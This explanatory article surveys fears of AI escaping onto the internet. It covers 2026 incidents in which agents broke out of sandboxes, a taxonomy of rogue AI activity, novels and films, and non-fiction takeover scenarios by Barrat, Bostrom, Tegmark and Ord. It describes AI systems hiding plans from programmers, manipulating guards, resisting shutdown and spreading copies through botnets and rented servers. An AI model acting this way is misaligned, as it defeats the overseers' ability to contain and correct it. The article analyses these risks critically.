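# The fear that an artificial general intelligence could escape into the internet and harm humanity, and the books about it

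## What people mean by an AI escaping

People who fear an AI escape imagine an artificial intelligence system that keeps running on computers outside the control of the company that built it and does harm that nobody can stop. The idea has appeared in novels and films for decades. In the non-fiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predicted that a model able to run code of its own design would probably find a way out of its container, as noted by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that writes about AI risk. The subject reached the general news in the summer of 2026, after AI systems under test at the developer OpenAI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

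In the usual story, which Tomas Pueyo (2026) tells in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, a malicious AI gets out of its containment and acts without restraint on the internet, then becomes uncontrollable and neutralises humanity or kills everyone. Barbara Ortutay (2026) collected more concrete versions for the Associated Press in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, thinks a swarm of AI systems able to take over the internet may be only six to twelve months away. Such a takeover could mean attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks. Other people fear subjection more than death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, asked how humans could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. The word "takeover"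 covers any outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people die.

Researchers and officials more often write "loss of control", a broader and looser term. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public sources, quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which defines the term as a situation where AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Almost nothing meets that definition, but the paper also notes that a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. The research group Apollo Research tried to sort these events into three bands: deviation (harm too small to have national consequences), bounded loss of control (severe damage that people can contain with difficulty) and strict loss of control (maximally severe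 and permanent damage). The escape in the popular story belongs in the last band, but a headline about loss of control may refer to any of the three.

### Six claims inside one story

The story sounds like a single prediction, but it joins six claims:

1. A capable enough AI system exists.
2. It wants something its makers do not want.
3. It gets out of the place where its makers confined it.
4. It survives outside and spreads.
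5. It gains power over the physical world.
6. People cannot stop it.

Each of these needs its own evidence. A program's escape from a test environment doesn't show that it could pay for a server next month, and a system could be brilliant at biology without having any aim its makers would object to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, similarly treats the ability to make copies, resistance to shutdown, power-seeking and situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is under test) as distinct properties. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses 29 tasks to score AI systems on misaligned motives, operational capability and weakened control. It then multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the total zero.

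The same logic applies to probabilities. Suppose each of the six claims had a 90% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had. The chance of all six coming true would then be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 50% for each claim, it would be about 1.6%. These figures are invented and illustrate only how much the total depends on each step. Each chance has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims came true. A system far cleverer than its guards would find it easier to get out, to spread and to resist, so it is a mistake to estimate the six chances in isolation and multiply them as if the claims were independent.

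Writers use two thresholds for AI capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. A single program could keep a firm's books, draft its contracts and then learn a new job. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No living chess champion can beat the best chess programs, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in programming, biology and persuasion.

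An AI system can be clever without being able to act. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, over many steps, towards a goal that someone gave it. If someone asks about a weekend in Lisbon, a chatbot suggests some hotels, while an agent compares the flights, fills in the forms and pays. The Journal's *What is an AI 'agent', how can it 'go rogue'* similarly says that a chatbot waits for a question, while an agent picks its own steps towards the goal. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that an agent's errors can reach beyond a single conversation.

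An AI escape would mostly involve copying a very large file containing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up after training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines, so the question of escape hardly arises for these open-weight models.

"Wants" is the vaguest word in the list. It need not imply feelings or malice. If a courier firm pays drivers by the parcel, they may throw parcels over fences to raise their count, though the firm wanted proper deliveries. Engineers worry about a similar gap between the goal they intended and the one that training instilled, and AI alignment is the work of closing it. People disagree about whether recent events show such a gap. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they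 were trained to do" inside very lax sandboxes. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert argues more generally that being able to do something is different from intending it, and that poor containment does not prove that a system chose to escape. That is true but of limited comfort, since an agent could still break into a stranger's server to finish its assigned task.

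An AI can escape only if something confines it. One form of confinement is a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program under test away from other systems. Pueyo compares it to an exam room with a guard at the door. The student can't leave but may ask for a book, which the guard fetches if the request seems reasonable. The guard stands for a proxy, a program that downloads approved software on the model's behalf. The proxy is also the weak spot, because anything that passes messages in and out is a possible escape route. An air gap is stricter because it separates a computer from every outside network. An example is an old laptop with no network cable or wireless card, whose owner moves files by memory stick.

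Computer crime offers precedents for how an AI might survive and spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. A botnet is a group of hijacked devices under one controller, such as thousands of home cameras and routers that flood a shop's website with requests without their owners noticing. AI self-replication would go further, because the system would install a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told Ortutay that an AI system could contact a company that rents out computing power and arrange to run there, either paying its own bill or running without the knowledge of the people who pay. It might then hack more hardware or find money, perhaps in Bitcoin.

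John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that this is "completely unrealistic" for now, because the smartest models need massive data centres that few places in the world have. This is probably the most concrete objection to the spreading step, but it won't hold indefinitely. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, common hardware. The paper also separates two dangers that news stories tend to merge: a person deliberately releasing an AI worm, and an agent copying itself on its own initiative, which the paper says faces additional barriers.

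An AI copy on a rented server has no direct way to do physical work. *Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) suggests that it could persuade people to do this work or hack machinery that it can program. The post borrows the attack graph from network security, where it maps the stepping stones an intruder might use and which of them open the way to others. For an AI, these stepping stones include money, stolen research and extra computing power. A graph is more robust than a single scenario because a critic who shows that one route to physical power is absurd hasn't ruled out the others. But drawing an arrow between two steps doesn't show that an AI could get from one to the other, and the post acknowledges that its endgame, an engineered disease, is a guess.

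Aguirre says people could not shut down an escaped AI: "They can't unplug you." The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players unplugged every server, internationally, after an AI went conspicuously rogue. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players counted this as a loss because they largely agreed that such a system would outmanoeuvre everyone else, so the result reflects their informed opinion but is weak evidence that the opinion is correct. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay by writers sceptical of sudden catastrophe, draws the opposite conclusion from the real events of 2026. It argues that people had time to react because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were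 still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

### Breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration

News coverage in 2026 used "rogue" and "escaped" for quite different events. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written that October, Oliver Sourbut (2026) named four types and warned that without clearer terms people would misunderstand each other, overreacting to some things and ignoring others.

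| Type | What happens | Everyday comparison | Status, by Sourbut's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | An AI system enters someone else's computer without permission | A burglar in a neighbour's house | Has happened |
| Breaking out | An AI system gets beyond its sandbox while still running on its developer's computers | A prisoner with a smuggled phone, still in the cell but able to act outside | Has happened |
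| Full escape | An AI system keeps running on computers its developer does not control and cannot switch off | A prisoner abroad under a new name | Hypothetical |
| Insider infiltration | An AI system in a trusted position inside an organisation works against it | A bank clerk who copies the vault keys | Hypothetical |

Breaking in is the most familiar of these, because human criminals do it every day. Sourbut estimates that cybercrime costs the world trillions of dollars a year, but calls it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching holes. He notes that attackers sometimes breach even air-gapped machines, through ingenuity or with an insider's help.

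An AI system can break into other computers without first escaping the environment it runs in. Mint's *A user's guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, by two Wall Street Journal reporters, points out that in many of the 2026 cases the testers had given the models internet access, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face attack first hacked their way out of a sandbox. Full escape would also require an agent to sustain itself. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* lists what that would take: income, a wallet whose keys the agent holds, computing power it buys for itself, and copies of itself. The July agents had none of these, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. ITWeb argues that each item is already for sale, so today's agents could become independent through purchasing decisions alone. That conclusion seems premature, because even if all the parts exist, an agent may fail to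 assemble them before anyone notices.

Sourbut calls full escape and insider infiltration "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The idea of an insider comes from personnel security, which protects an organisation from its own trusted staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) criticises the lack of contact between specialists in personnel security and AI, although organisations are giving AI tools work that trusted people used to do. An insider already has access, and Morgan S's attack graph starts inside the AI company, with a small unmonitored deployment that grows into a larger one before it reaches the internet.

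### Harm without a superintelligence, and without the internet

The main counterargument to the escape story accepts that AI can do great harm but denies that this requires superintelligence or internet access. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) says to "forget AGI and superintelligence timelines" because current models already carry out sophisticated, multistep cyberattacks. Morgan S argues that an AI system in charge of a large robot army would have to do little besides disable its own off switch, so an AI needs less intelligence to do serious harm when people give it more power. An AI that controls a machine can injure someone without a network connection, and one that only gives advice can do damage through the people who follow it. People can also lose control of an AI that never escapes, by relying on it for important decisions until their own control wears away. The *International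 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this passive loss of control from the active kind, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to contain them.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Fiction is evidence about the people who write and watch it. A film in which a computer seizes the missiles shows what audiences could imagine that year, and perhaps what later engineers grew up fearing, but the screenwriter shapes the plot to suit the story. Non-fiction books offer arguments that readers can check for gaps. A sound argument can show that the six claims fit together and break no known rule of computing, but judging how likely they are also requires outside evidence.

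Experiments provide some evidence about escape, mostly about whether an AI can get out and spread. Researchers can give a model access to a vulnerable machine and count how often it installs a copy of itself there. If they told it to try and chose the target, a success shows that it can copy itself under those conditions, but not whether it would try without being told or could keep running for a week against active defenders.

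Real incidents involve real defences and break-ins that nobody ordered, but they are much weaker evidence about motive. AI as Normal Technology describes how AI safety researchers saw the summer's events as a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners saw companies that had skipped basic precautions. More incidents of the same sort will not settle that disagreement by themselves. The lack of a full escape so far is also weak evidence about systems a few years more capable.

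Surveys measure how many people fear extinction from AI. Widespread fear matters politically, whether or not it is justified, but even specialists are guessing when they estimate the probability of an event with no precedent. Accident records are stronger evidence. In 2024, a faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, proving that a failure in connected software can do large-scale damage in the physical world. The incident involved no rogue AI, and it doesn't show how much damage a superintelligence would add.

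## Novels and films about machines that take over through networks

Stories about machines that displace their makers are older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country have banned machinery for fear of what it might evolve into. The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers kill nearly everyone, but they have to do it in person. Once writers knew about telephone exchanges and linked computers, they could imagine a machine that was in many places at once and could not be shut off from any single point.

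In most of these stories, people give a machine control of something dangerous, a program spreads by copying itself, or a network grows until it becomes conscious.

### People hand over the controls

D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, published *Colossus* in 1966 and set it in the 1990s. In the novel, Charles Forbin has built a computer in the Rocky Mountains to run the nuclear arsenal of the "United States of North America". The President makes the handover irreversible because he thinks an unemotional machine that nobody can interfere with will make the world safer.

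Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and asks for a line to it. Both governments agree. The machines start with mathematics and before long are trading scientific theories that nobody on either side can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the line, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the line is restored. The leaders give in and the machines destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

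Forbin pretends to have an affair with a colleague so that he can organise a resistance in private. They plan to disable the warheads one by one during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates a sabotaged warhead in its silo and punishes the Americans by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. At the end it orders an even larger computer to be built on the Isle of Wight and assures Forbin that humanity will come to love Colossus.

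Colossus never leaves its mountain, and it pursues the goal its makers gave it, which was to prevent war. It is more intelligent than people, but its power over them depends little on that. A much less intelligent machine with the same missiles and the same readiness to fire them could have dictated similar terms. In the film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Forbin concludes that the missiles are the computer's only real power.

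The computer in the film *WarGames* (1983) is dangerous without being more intelligent than people. The American military puts it in charge of launching missiles after some officers fail to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager looking for computer games dials into it by modem and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from a real war and tries to win. Everyone in the control room understands the situation better than it does until it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that some games have no winner.

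### A program copies itself

Of the older novels, Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) comes closest to the escape that people fear today. Gregory Burgess, a student at the University of Waterloo, writes a program in 1974 to break into IBM mainframes. The program follows any telecommunications link it can find and tries to get into the computer at the other end. If it fails, it records the failure and adjusts its next attempt. If it succeeds, it reserves memory on that computer and installs a copy of itself, with everything it has learned.

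The university catches Gregory and expels him. He rents time on commercial computers and improves the program's ability to hide. When the program starts to spread, he sends a second program to kill it, hears nothing more and assumes it worked. Three years later a message for him appears on a terminal at work. P-1 now occupies 20,000 mainframes, almost every computer in the United States, and converses in fluent English.

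Ryan takes unusual care to explain where the machine's wishes come from. Gregory had told the program to look for more resources and to avoid detection. In the novel these instructions act like hunger and fear, and with enough memory they make P-1 self-aware. It wants to survive, so it looks for a secure home in a military computer and for a human who will help it. When an investigator named Burke seems dangerous, P-1 alters an air traffic display so that the controller gives Burke's plane fatal instructions. Yet it later agrees to let soldiers into its building rather than kill them.

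P-1 starts as a program for breaking into computers and becomes intelligent because it spreads, whereas in most present-day versions of the fear a system spreads because it is already intelligent. This makes the early part of the novel more believable than the later part. The 20,000 mainframes have 5,800 megabytes of memory between them, less than many phones have today. Donald Byrd complained in the computer magazine *BYTE* in 1981 that Ryan expected too much of 1970s machines and could have set the story in the 1990s, on imaginary machines. John Thickstun's point about massive data centres is much the same complaint, applied to larger amounts of computing power.

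The computing term "worm" comes from John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), published two years before Ryan's novel. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is on the run from a government programme that trains gifted children. He can reprogram the continent's data network from a telephone, and does so to give himself one new identity after another. Brunner called the programs that travel through this network "tapeworms". Haflinger eventually releases one that opens the secrets of government and business to the public, and nobody can kill it while the network exists. The tapeworm has no wishes and almost no intelligence. Haflinger chose its purpose, and Brunner sides with him.

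Programs of this kind existed before they were called worms. In 1971 an engineer in Massachusetts wrote one called Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message inviting people to catch it. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, two researchers at Xerox in California, borrowed the word "worm" from Brunner for their own experiments, which they described in 1982. Their worms looked for idle office computers and used them to run useful jobs. One night they left a small worm running, and in the morning they found crashed machines all over the building. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp stopped every copy by sending a shutdown message they had prepared in advance. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program, later known as the Morris worm, that spread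 through thousands of computers on the early internet much faster than he had intended.

So fiction and engineering influenced each other. Unlike Gregory, the real experimenters at Xerox had a working way to stop their program and could see whether it had stopped.

Later films featured much more powerful machines that could copy themselves. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet is a defence computer that people have connected to everything, rather like Colossus. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's central computer and discover that it has none, because Skynet is software running on ordinary machines everywhere. The military had released it to fight a computer virus that Skynet itself had created. Skynet regards people as a threat and wants them dead. Its intelligence helped it deceive the military, but it still needed people to release it.

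*Transcendence* (2014) is closer to current worries about money and computing power. Colleagues of Will Caster, a dying scientist, upload his mind to a computer, and he copies himself across the internet so that nobody can switch him off. He funds his research by trading stocks. He is far more intelligent than anyone else and seems to want to repair the planet, but people stop him with a virus made from his own source code. Claire Evans objected in *Vice* that such a mind would have rearranged its programming long before then.

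### The network itself wakes up

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", a dangerous machine intelligence emerges without anyone building it, after satellites join the world's telephone systems together. The telephone switches come to act like the neurons of a brain. One day in 1975 every phone on Earth rings at once, and a group of engineers slowly work out that the sound was the cry of a newborn mind. The new intelligence begins to interfere with military systems. The engineers decide to shut down the satellites, but the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground.

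The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Playboy* entry dates the story to the magazine's January 1964 issue. It also credits the story with giving Tim Berners-Lee one of the ideas that led to the internet, although he invented the World Wide Web, which runs on the internet.

The mind in Clarke's story is free from the moment it exists, so it has nothing to escape from. It hardly has a plan and behaves like an infant trying out its limbs. It is dangerous because the systems it controls include weapons. It only needs to take control before the engineers understand what has happened, and it can do that without being smarter than they are.

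This is the weakest of the three plots as a forecast, because a large number of connections is not enough to make a mind. Today's AI systems get their abilities from training, which repeatedly adjusts their weights to improve their output, and nobody trained the telephone network to do anything. The ending is more plausible. Operators who can reach a machine only through a network may be unable to switch it off if they lose the network, even if the machine has no mind.

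### Stories of captivity and stories of slaughter

People who say that AI will "enslave or kill us" are combining two different traditions. Colossus belongs to the first. It holds humanity captive and kills thousands to enforce its orders, but it aims to keep the rest alive and at peace.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a gentler and more disturbing story about captivity. Its humanoid robots follow a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in town and offer their help for free, and householders let them in. Since almost any activity carries some risk of injury, they gradually take over driving, cooking and carpentry, until people have nothing left to do but sit. They treat unhappiness as a medical problem. Their inventor, Sledge, made them after a terrible war to protect people from themselves. A central machine on a distant planet directs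 all of them, so destroying one robot doesn't stop the others. Sledge tries to destroy the central machine from afar but fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain, which leaves him content.

The humanoids are strong, tireless and well coordinated, which matters more than any brilliance. They pursue almost exactly the goal Sledge gave them, but he left out everything that people value besides safety.

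In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a supercomputer to run a world war too complicated for human generals. The computers link up and become one mind, AM, which uses the weapons people gave it against all of humanity. AM wants revenge on humans for giving it a mind but no worthwhile use for it, so it spares five people to torture them underground forever. Four of them eventually die quickly, killed by their companions, and AM turns the last into a shapeless creature that cannot harm itself.

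In Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011), an AI called Archos R-14 decides to wipe out humanity so that other life on Earth can survive. Its motive is less personal than AM's, because it admires life in general. It escapes by spreading a virus through automated products, including cars and household robots, then waits until "Zero Hour", when these machines attack their owners together. Archos is cleverer than its makers, but it relies on people having already filled their streets and homes with machines that accept remote instructions.

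### The story in the 2020s

The two *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025 brought the network plot to a mass audience. Their villain, the Entity, begins as a state cyberweapon, gets onto the internet and enters the systems of banks, armies and intelligence agencies. It can fake voices and images so well that nobody can trust what appears on a screen. In the first film, American intelligence staff retype their digital records on paper before the Entity can alter them. In the second, it takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another and plans to survive a nuclear war in a protected data vault in South Africa. The Entity predicts people's moves better than any human could, but it still needs a human agent to carry out tasks for it.

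Alan Safahi's lesser-known 2026 novel, *Utopia: The First Awakening*, goes into more practical detail. In *Please Don't Let the AI Read This*, Safahi (2026) explains that sensible people kept asking him how a computer with no hands could kill anybody, and that he wrote the novel around that question. His superintelligence, Hexelon, runs the factories, power grids, water plants and hospitals. A man named Eli Haman replaces the line of code that makes it wait for human approval with one that lets it proceed. By the next morning, maintenance robots have cut the power across a continent.

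The humans eventually shut down the network worldwide, in about two minutes. This doesn't help, because Hexelon has already stored its orders inside thousands of separate machines. It has also released an engineered plague. Later it sends microscopic machines along ordinary maintenance routes to damage transformers, water filters and hospital generators, keeping each fault small enough to pass for wear. Hexelon must be very clever to plan all this months ahead, but by Safahi's own list it also needs robots that people installed, factories whose records nobody read in time, and one person to remove the safeguard.

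Safahi is promoting his own book, so his essay is evidence of what a novelist in 2026 expects readers to find credible. Still, the story has changed noticeably since 1966, when Jones had to invent a fortress and a president foolish enough to hand over the missiles. In *Utopia*, the handover happens through a long series of sensible purchases that nobody involved thinks of as arming a computer.

### The complaint about malice

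Many AI researchers dislike these stories. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has complained that the picture of AI in the *Terminator* films doesn't match how people build it. Skynet turns murderous almost as soon as it becomes self-aware, as if hatred came with consciousness. AM sulks and gloats like a human tyrant. Humans evolved to feel rivalry and resentment, and a program has no obvious reason to share those feelings. This would be a strong reason to dismiss the fear of AI if that fear depended on machines hating us.

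In the non-fiction case, a machine could harm people without malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2015 that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared humanity to ants on land that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric project, though the engineer has nothing against ants. A machine with a badly chosen goal might likewise treat people as something in its way.

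Fiction made the point that machines can do harm without malice long before Hawking did. The humanoids are kind, and the computer in *WarGames* is playing a game. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew because it believes that their plan to disconnect it endangers the mission. Safahi gives Hexelon no feelings. The complaint about malice applies to AM and largely to Skynet, but not to many of the best stories. A machine could do great harm without hating anyone, but that is no reason to expect that a real system would have a harmful goal or the means to pursue it.

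The needs of storytelling also distort these plots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written of a "good story bias", a pull towards scenarios that make a good plot. Audiences want a contest, so the machine must be frightening but beatable. One of Hexelon's later weapons is a group of nearly a thousand self-copying specks on the sea floor. They double in number every quarter of an hour, and the defenders have a little over an hour to act. There would be about 16,000 specks after an hour and roughly a quadrillion after ten, so the deadline comes early enough for the rescue a thriller needs. The bias can make AI look too dangerous, because the story needs a villain, or not dangerous enough, because the heroes must have a chance.

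### What could be imagined, and when

The fear in these works is decades older than today's AI companies. By 1947 a writer had imagined machines that ruined human life by obeying a well-meant rule. By the mid-1960s others had imagined an off switch that stopped working and a government that deliberately gave up control. By 1977 Ryan had described a program that copied itself, hid and looked for more computing power. Today's companies therefore cannot have invented the fear to make their products sound impressive, though they may well benefit from it.

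These novels and films are not evidence that the events they depict are likely. Writers influence one another, so a hundred films about rogue computers are mostly retellings of one idea rather than independent predictions. Writers also choose plots for their drama. A program that escaped, failed to pay for its servers and stopped running within a week would make a dull film, so the lack of such films doesn't show that this outcome is improbable.

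## The escape scenarios in non-fiction books, step by step

Non-fiction writers tell much the same stories as novelists, but they want readers to believe the events could happen. They therefore have to explain each step, which lets critics challenge each step separately. Most of their books contain one detailed scenario, along with arguments about why a machine would seek power and why people would fail to stop it.

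Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, wrote the forerunner of these books, *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover would then be almost inevitable. In his account, the takeover happens without an escape. Firms automate because it pays, and armies give their robots more freedom because rival armies do. Some machines that can alter themselves gradually develop a "will to survive", and these machines resist being switched off. People end up as "merely an insignificant historical dot".

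The publisher promised in its blurb that robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, but none did. Reviewers disliked Warwick's habit of giving machines human motives. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, cited a passage in which the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately lets Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. Warwick's takeover scenario involved no breakout and no internet, and most later writers told a more dramatic story.

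### Talking past the guards

The documentary film-maker James Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* (2013) with an AI called the Busy Child, which is rewriting its own program on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. Starting from human level, that would take about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes. The statistician I. J. Good called this kind of runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Barrat's version assumes that the two-hundredth improvement is as easy to find as the first. He gives the computer's speed as 36.8 petaflops, which he estimates is about twice that of a human brain. Supercomputers passed that speed years ago without an intelligence explosion, so speed alone is not enough to cause one.

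The scientists had connected the Busy Child to the internet while it was learning, then cut it off as the intelligence explosion approached. Their one rule is never to connect it to any network. Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. A clever prisoner might offer them cheese, riches and longer lives, or warn that the cats are surely building their own superintelligence and offer protection from them. The AI could also stop responding until someone attached a laptop to find out what was wrong, or hide its code inside a gift of useful software. It can run many copies of itself to rehearse these plans, and a single mistake by the guards would be enough for it to escape.

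Once online, the AI hides copies of itself in rented computers and botnets. It then takes control of electricity, water, fuel and communications, and blackmails people into supplying factories and robot bodies. Finally, although it feels no ill will towards anyone, it builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and turn everything into raw material for its projects, and the waste heat burns up the living world.

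Barrat's arithmetic for this ending is wrong. He says the tiny machines would take a minute and a half to make each copy and would number 68 billion after ten hours. At that speed, the 36 doublings needed to reach 68 billion would take less than an hour. His totals match a passage in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), where each copy takes a thousand seconds. The error hardly affects the argument, since the main difficulty is that nobody knows how to build such a machine.

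Barrat says that extinction is "not just possible, but likely" unless people start preparing very carefully. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in the *New Yorker*, doubted that every complex goal-driven system would try to survive and gather resources, but thought Barrat was right to raise the question.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is drier and more careful. Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build a system that needs their help to improve. In the second, the system becomes better than they are at designing AI and takes over most of the work, until it is "strongly superintelligent" (quoted in a book blogger's chapter summary, *Superintelligence*, 2020). By then it can give itself any skills it lacks, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, scientific research or making money.

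In the third phase, the system makes a long-term plan and hides it from its programmers, who would otherwise switch it off. If they have isolated it, it persuades them to give it internet access or finds a flaw in its confinement. It uses the internet to gather computing power, information and money. In the fourth phase, it no longer needs secrecy. It might kill everyone at once with a weapon it has prepared, or cover the planet with its own construction projects and leave people nowhere to live.

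Bostrom adds that the machine would not choose a plan that people today can see would fail, which rules out the plans in most films. This is a fair assumption about a superintelligence, but it also protects the scenario from criticism, because if a reader finds a flaw in one plan, Bostrom can answer that the machine would have picked another.

His premise is easier to test. He infers from people's dominance over other animals, which he attributes to a fairly small mental advantage, that a much greater intelligence would have extreme power. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 discussion by a group reading the book together, includes a reply from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis noted that earlier large increases in brain size had brought animals no such power, and asked whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. One member of the group worried that a less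 intelligent AI, one that beat everyone at finance or war alone and worked inside an ordinary hedge fund or army, might be impossible to stop in time.

The book made the subject respectable. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in the academic journal *Futures*. Elon Musk endorsed its warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

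### A takeover in which the machine stays in its box

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which people use a confined AI to take over the world. Nautilus magazine published the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, has built an AI called Prometheus. It is poor at most things but very good at programming other AI systems. It has no internet connection and learns from a stored copy of much of the web.

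The team starts it at nine on a Friday morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and by two in the afternoon the fifth version has astonished its makers. By nightfall they are using it to make money, starting with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online chores. Every dollar the team spends on rented computers earns more than two, and the customers pay within about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. The team stops at $1 million a day to avoid attention.

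Computer games would pay far better, but the team's security specialist objects. A game has to run on the customer's machine, and nobody fully understands the code Prometheus writes, so it might contain something that spreads. The team chooses animated films instead, because a film cannot act on its own. After three months its film company earns over $100 million a day.

The team then hires thousands of engineers and gives them research reports by Prometheus, pretending that they come from colleagues at other sites. Secretly owned companies launch better batteries, new drugs and robots that gradually replace most workers in manufacturing and farming. Within a year of the launch, the team adds free news channels, which win the public's trust. About two years after the launch, it starts using them to change people's minds. Voters elect parties that favour lower taxes, smaller armies and less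 government. A charitable alliance funded by the team takes over what governments used to do, and a few dictators who refuse to be bought fall in organised coups. By the end, a single group runs the planet, and most people tell pollsters that life is getting better.

In this story, people lose without a battle, and the machine never escapes. Prometheus is superintelligent, but it reaches the network only through its owners, who post its films and publish its news. The story is a warning about whoever owns such a machine, a danger that escape stories tend to leave out. It also depends on perfect secrecy, because hundreds of companies, a team of lawyers and several coups would all have to stay hidden for years.

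Impett writes in *Prometheus Wired*, a review in *New Left Review*, that Tegmark insists Prometheus would be bound to escape its makers' control. Tegmark retells the story in his fourth chapter, in a version that SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, describes as more sinister. In one variant, Prometheus studies its keepers, picks out a man grieving for his wife and wins his help by imitating her. Once free, it can do for itself everything the Omegas did with it.

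Tegmark presents all this as fiction and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Later in the book he describes about a dozen possible futures. The machines wipe people out in one, keep a few in a kind of zoo in another, and protect humanity in others.

### Steps that criminals have already taken

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, spends only a few pages on an AI takeover in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the ways humanity could lose its future. Nautilus published an extract from these pages as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*. Ord begins with real progress, including a 2015 program that taught itself dozens of Atari games using only the score and the pixels on the screen.

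In Ord's sketch, an AI system gets access to the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers. To be sure of removing it, people would have to wipe hard drives all over the world. It then hijacks millions more machines to form a botnet for computing power. It steals money from the accounts of the machines' owners, hires some people with that money, and blackmails or persuades others. By this point it resembles a rich criminal organisation, except that the police cannot arrest it.

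Ord stresses that human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. The AI he describes could therefore get this far without new science or superhuman intelligence. He admits that the next step is more speculative. The AI might improve itself, invent weapons, manipulate world leaders or get its human helpers to use existing weapons of mass destruction. The scenario requires only that people permanently lose control of their future, not that they all die.

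This is the easiest scenario to check, since each early step has a human precedent. But different criminals took those steps, using different skills, and most of them relied on cash and friends in the physical world. It would be new for one system to take all of those steps in sequence while the police and security companies hunted for it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from badly aligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten.

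### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the danger for two decades, and Soares runs it. In 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The middle third of the book is a single story about an AI called Sable.

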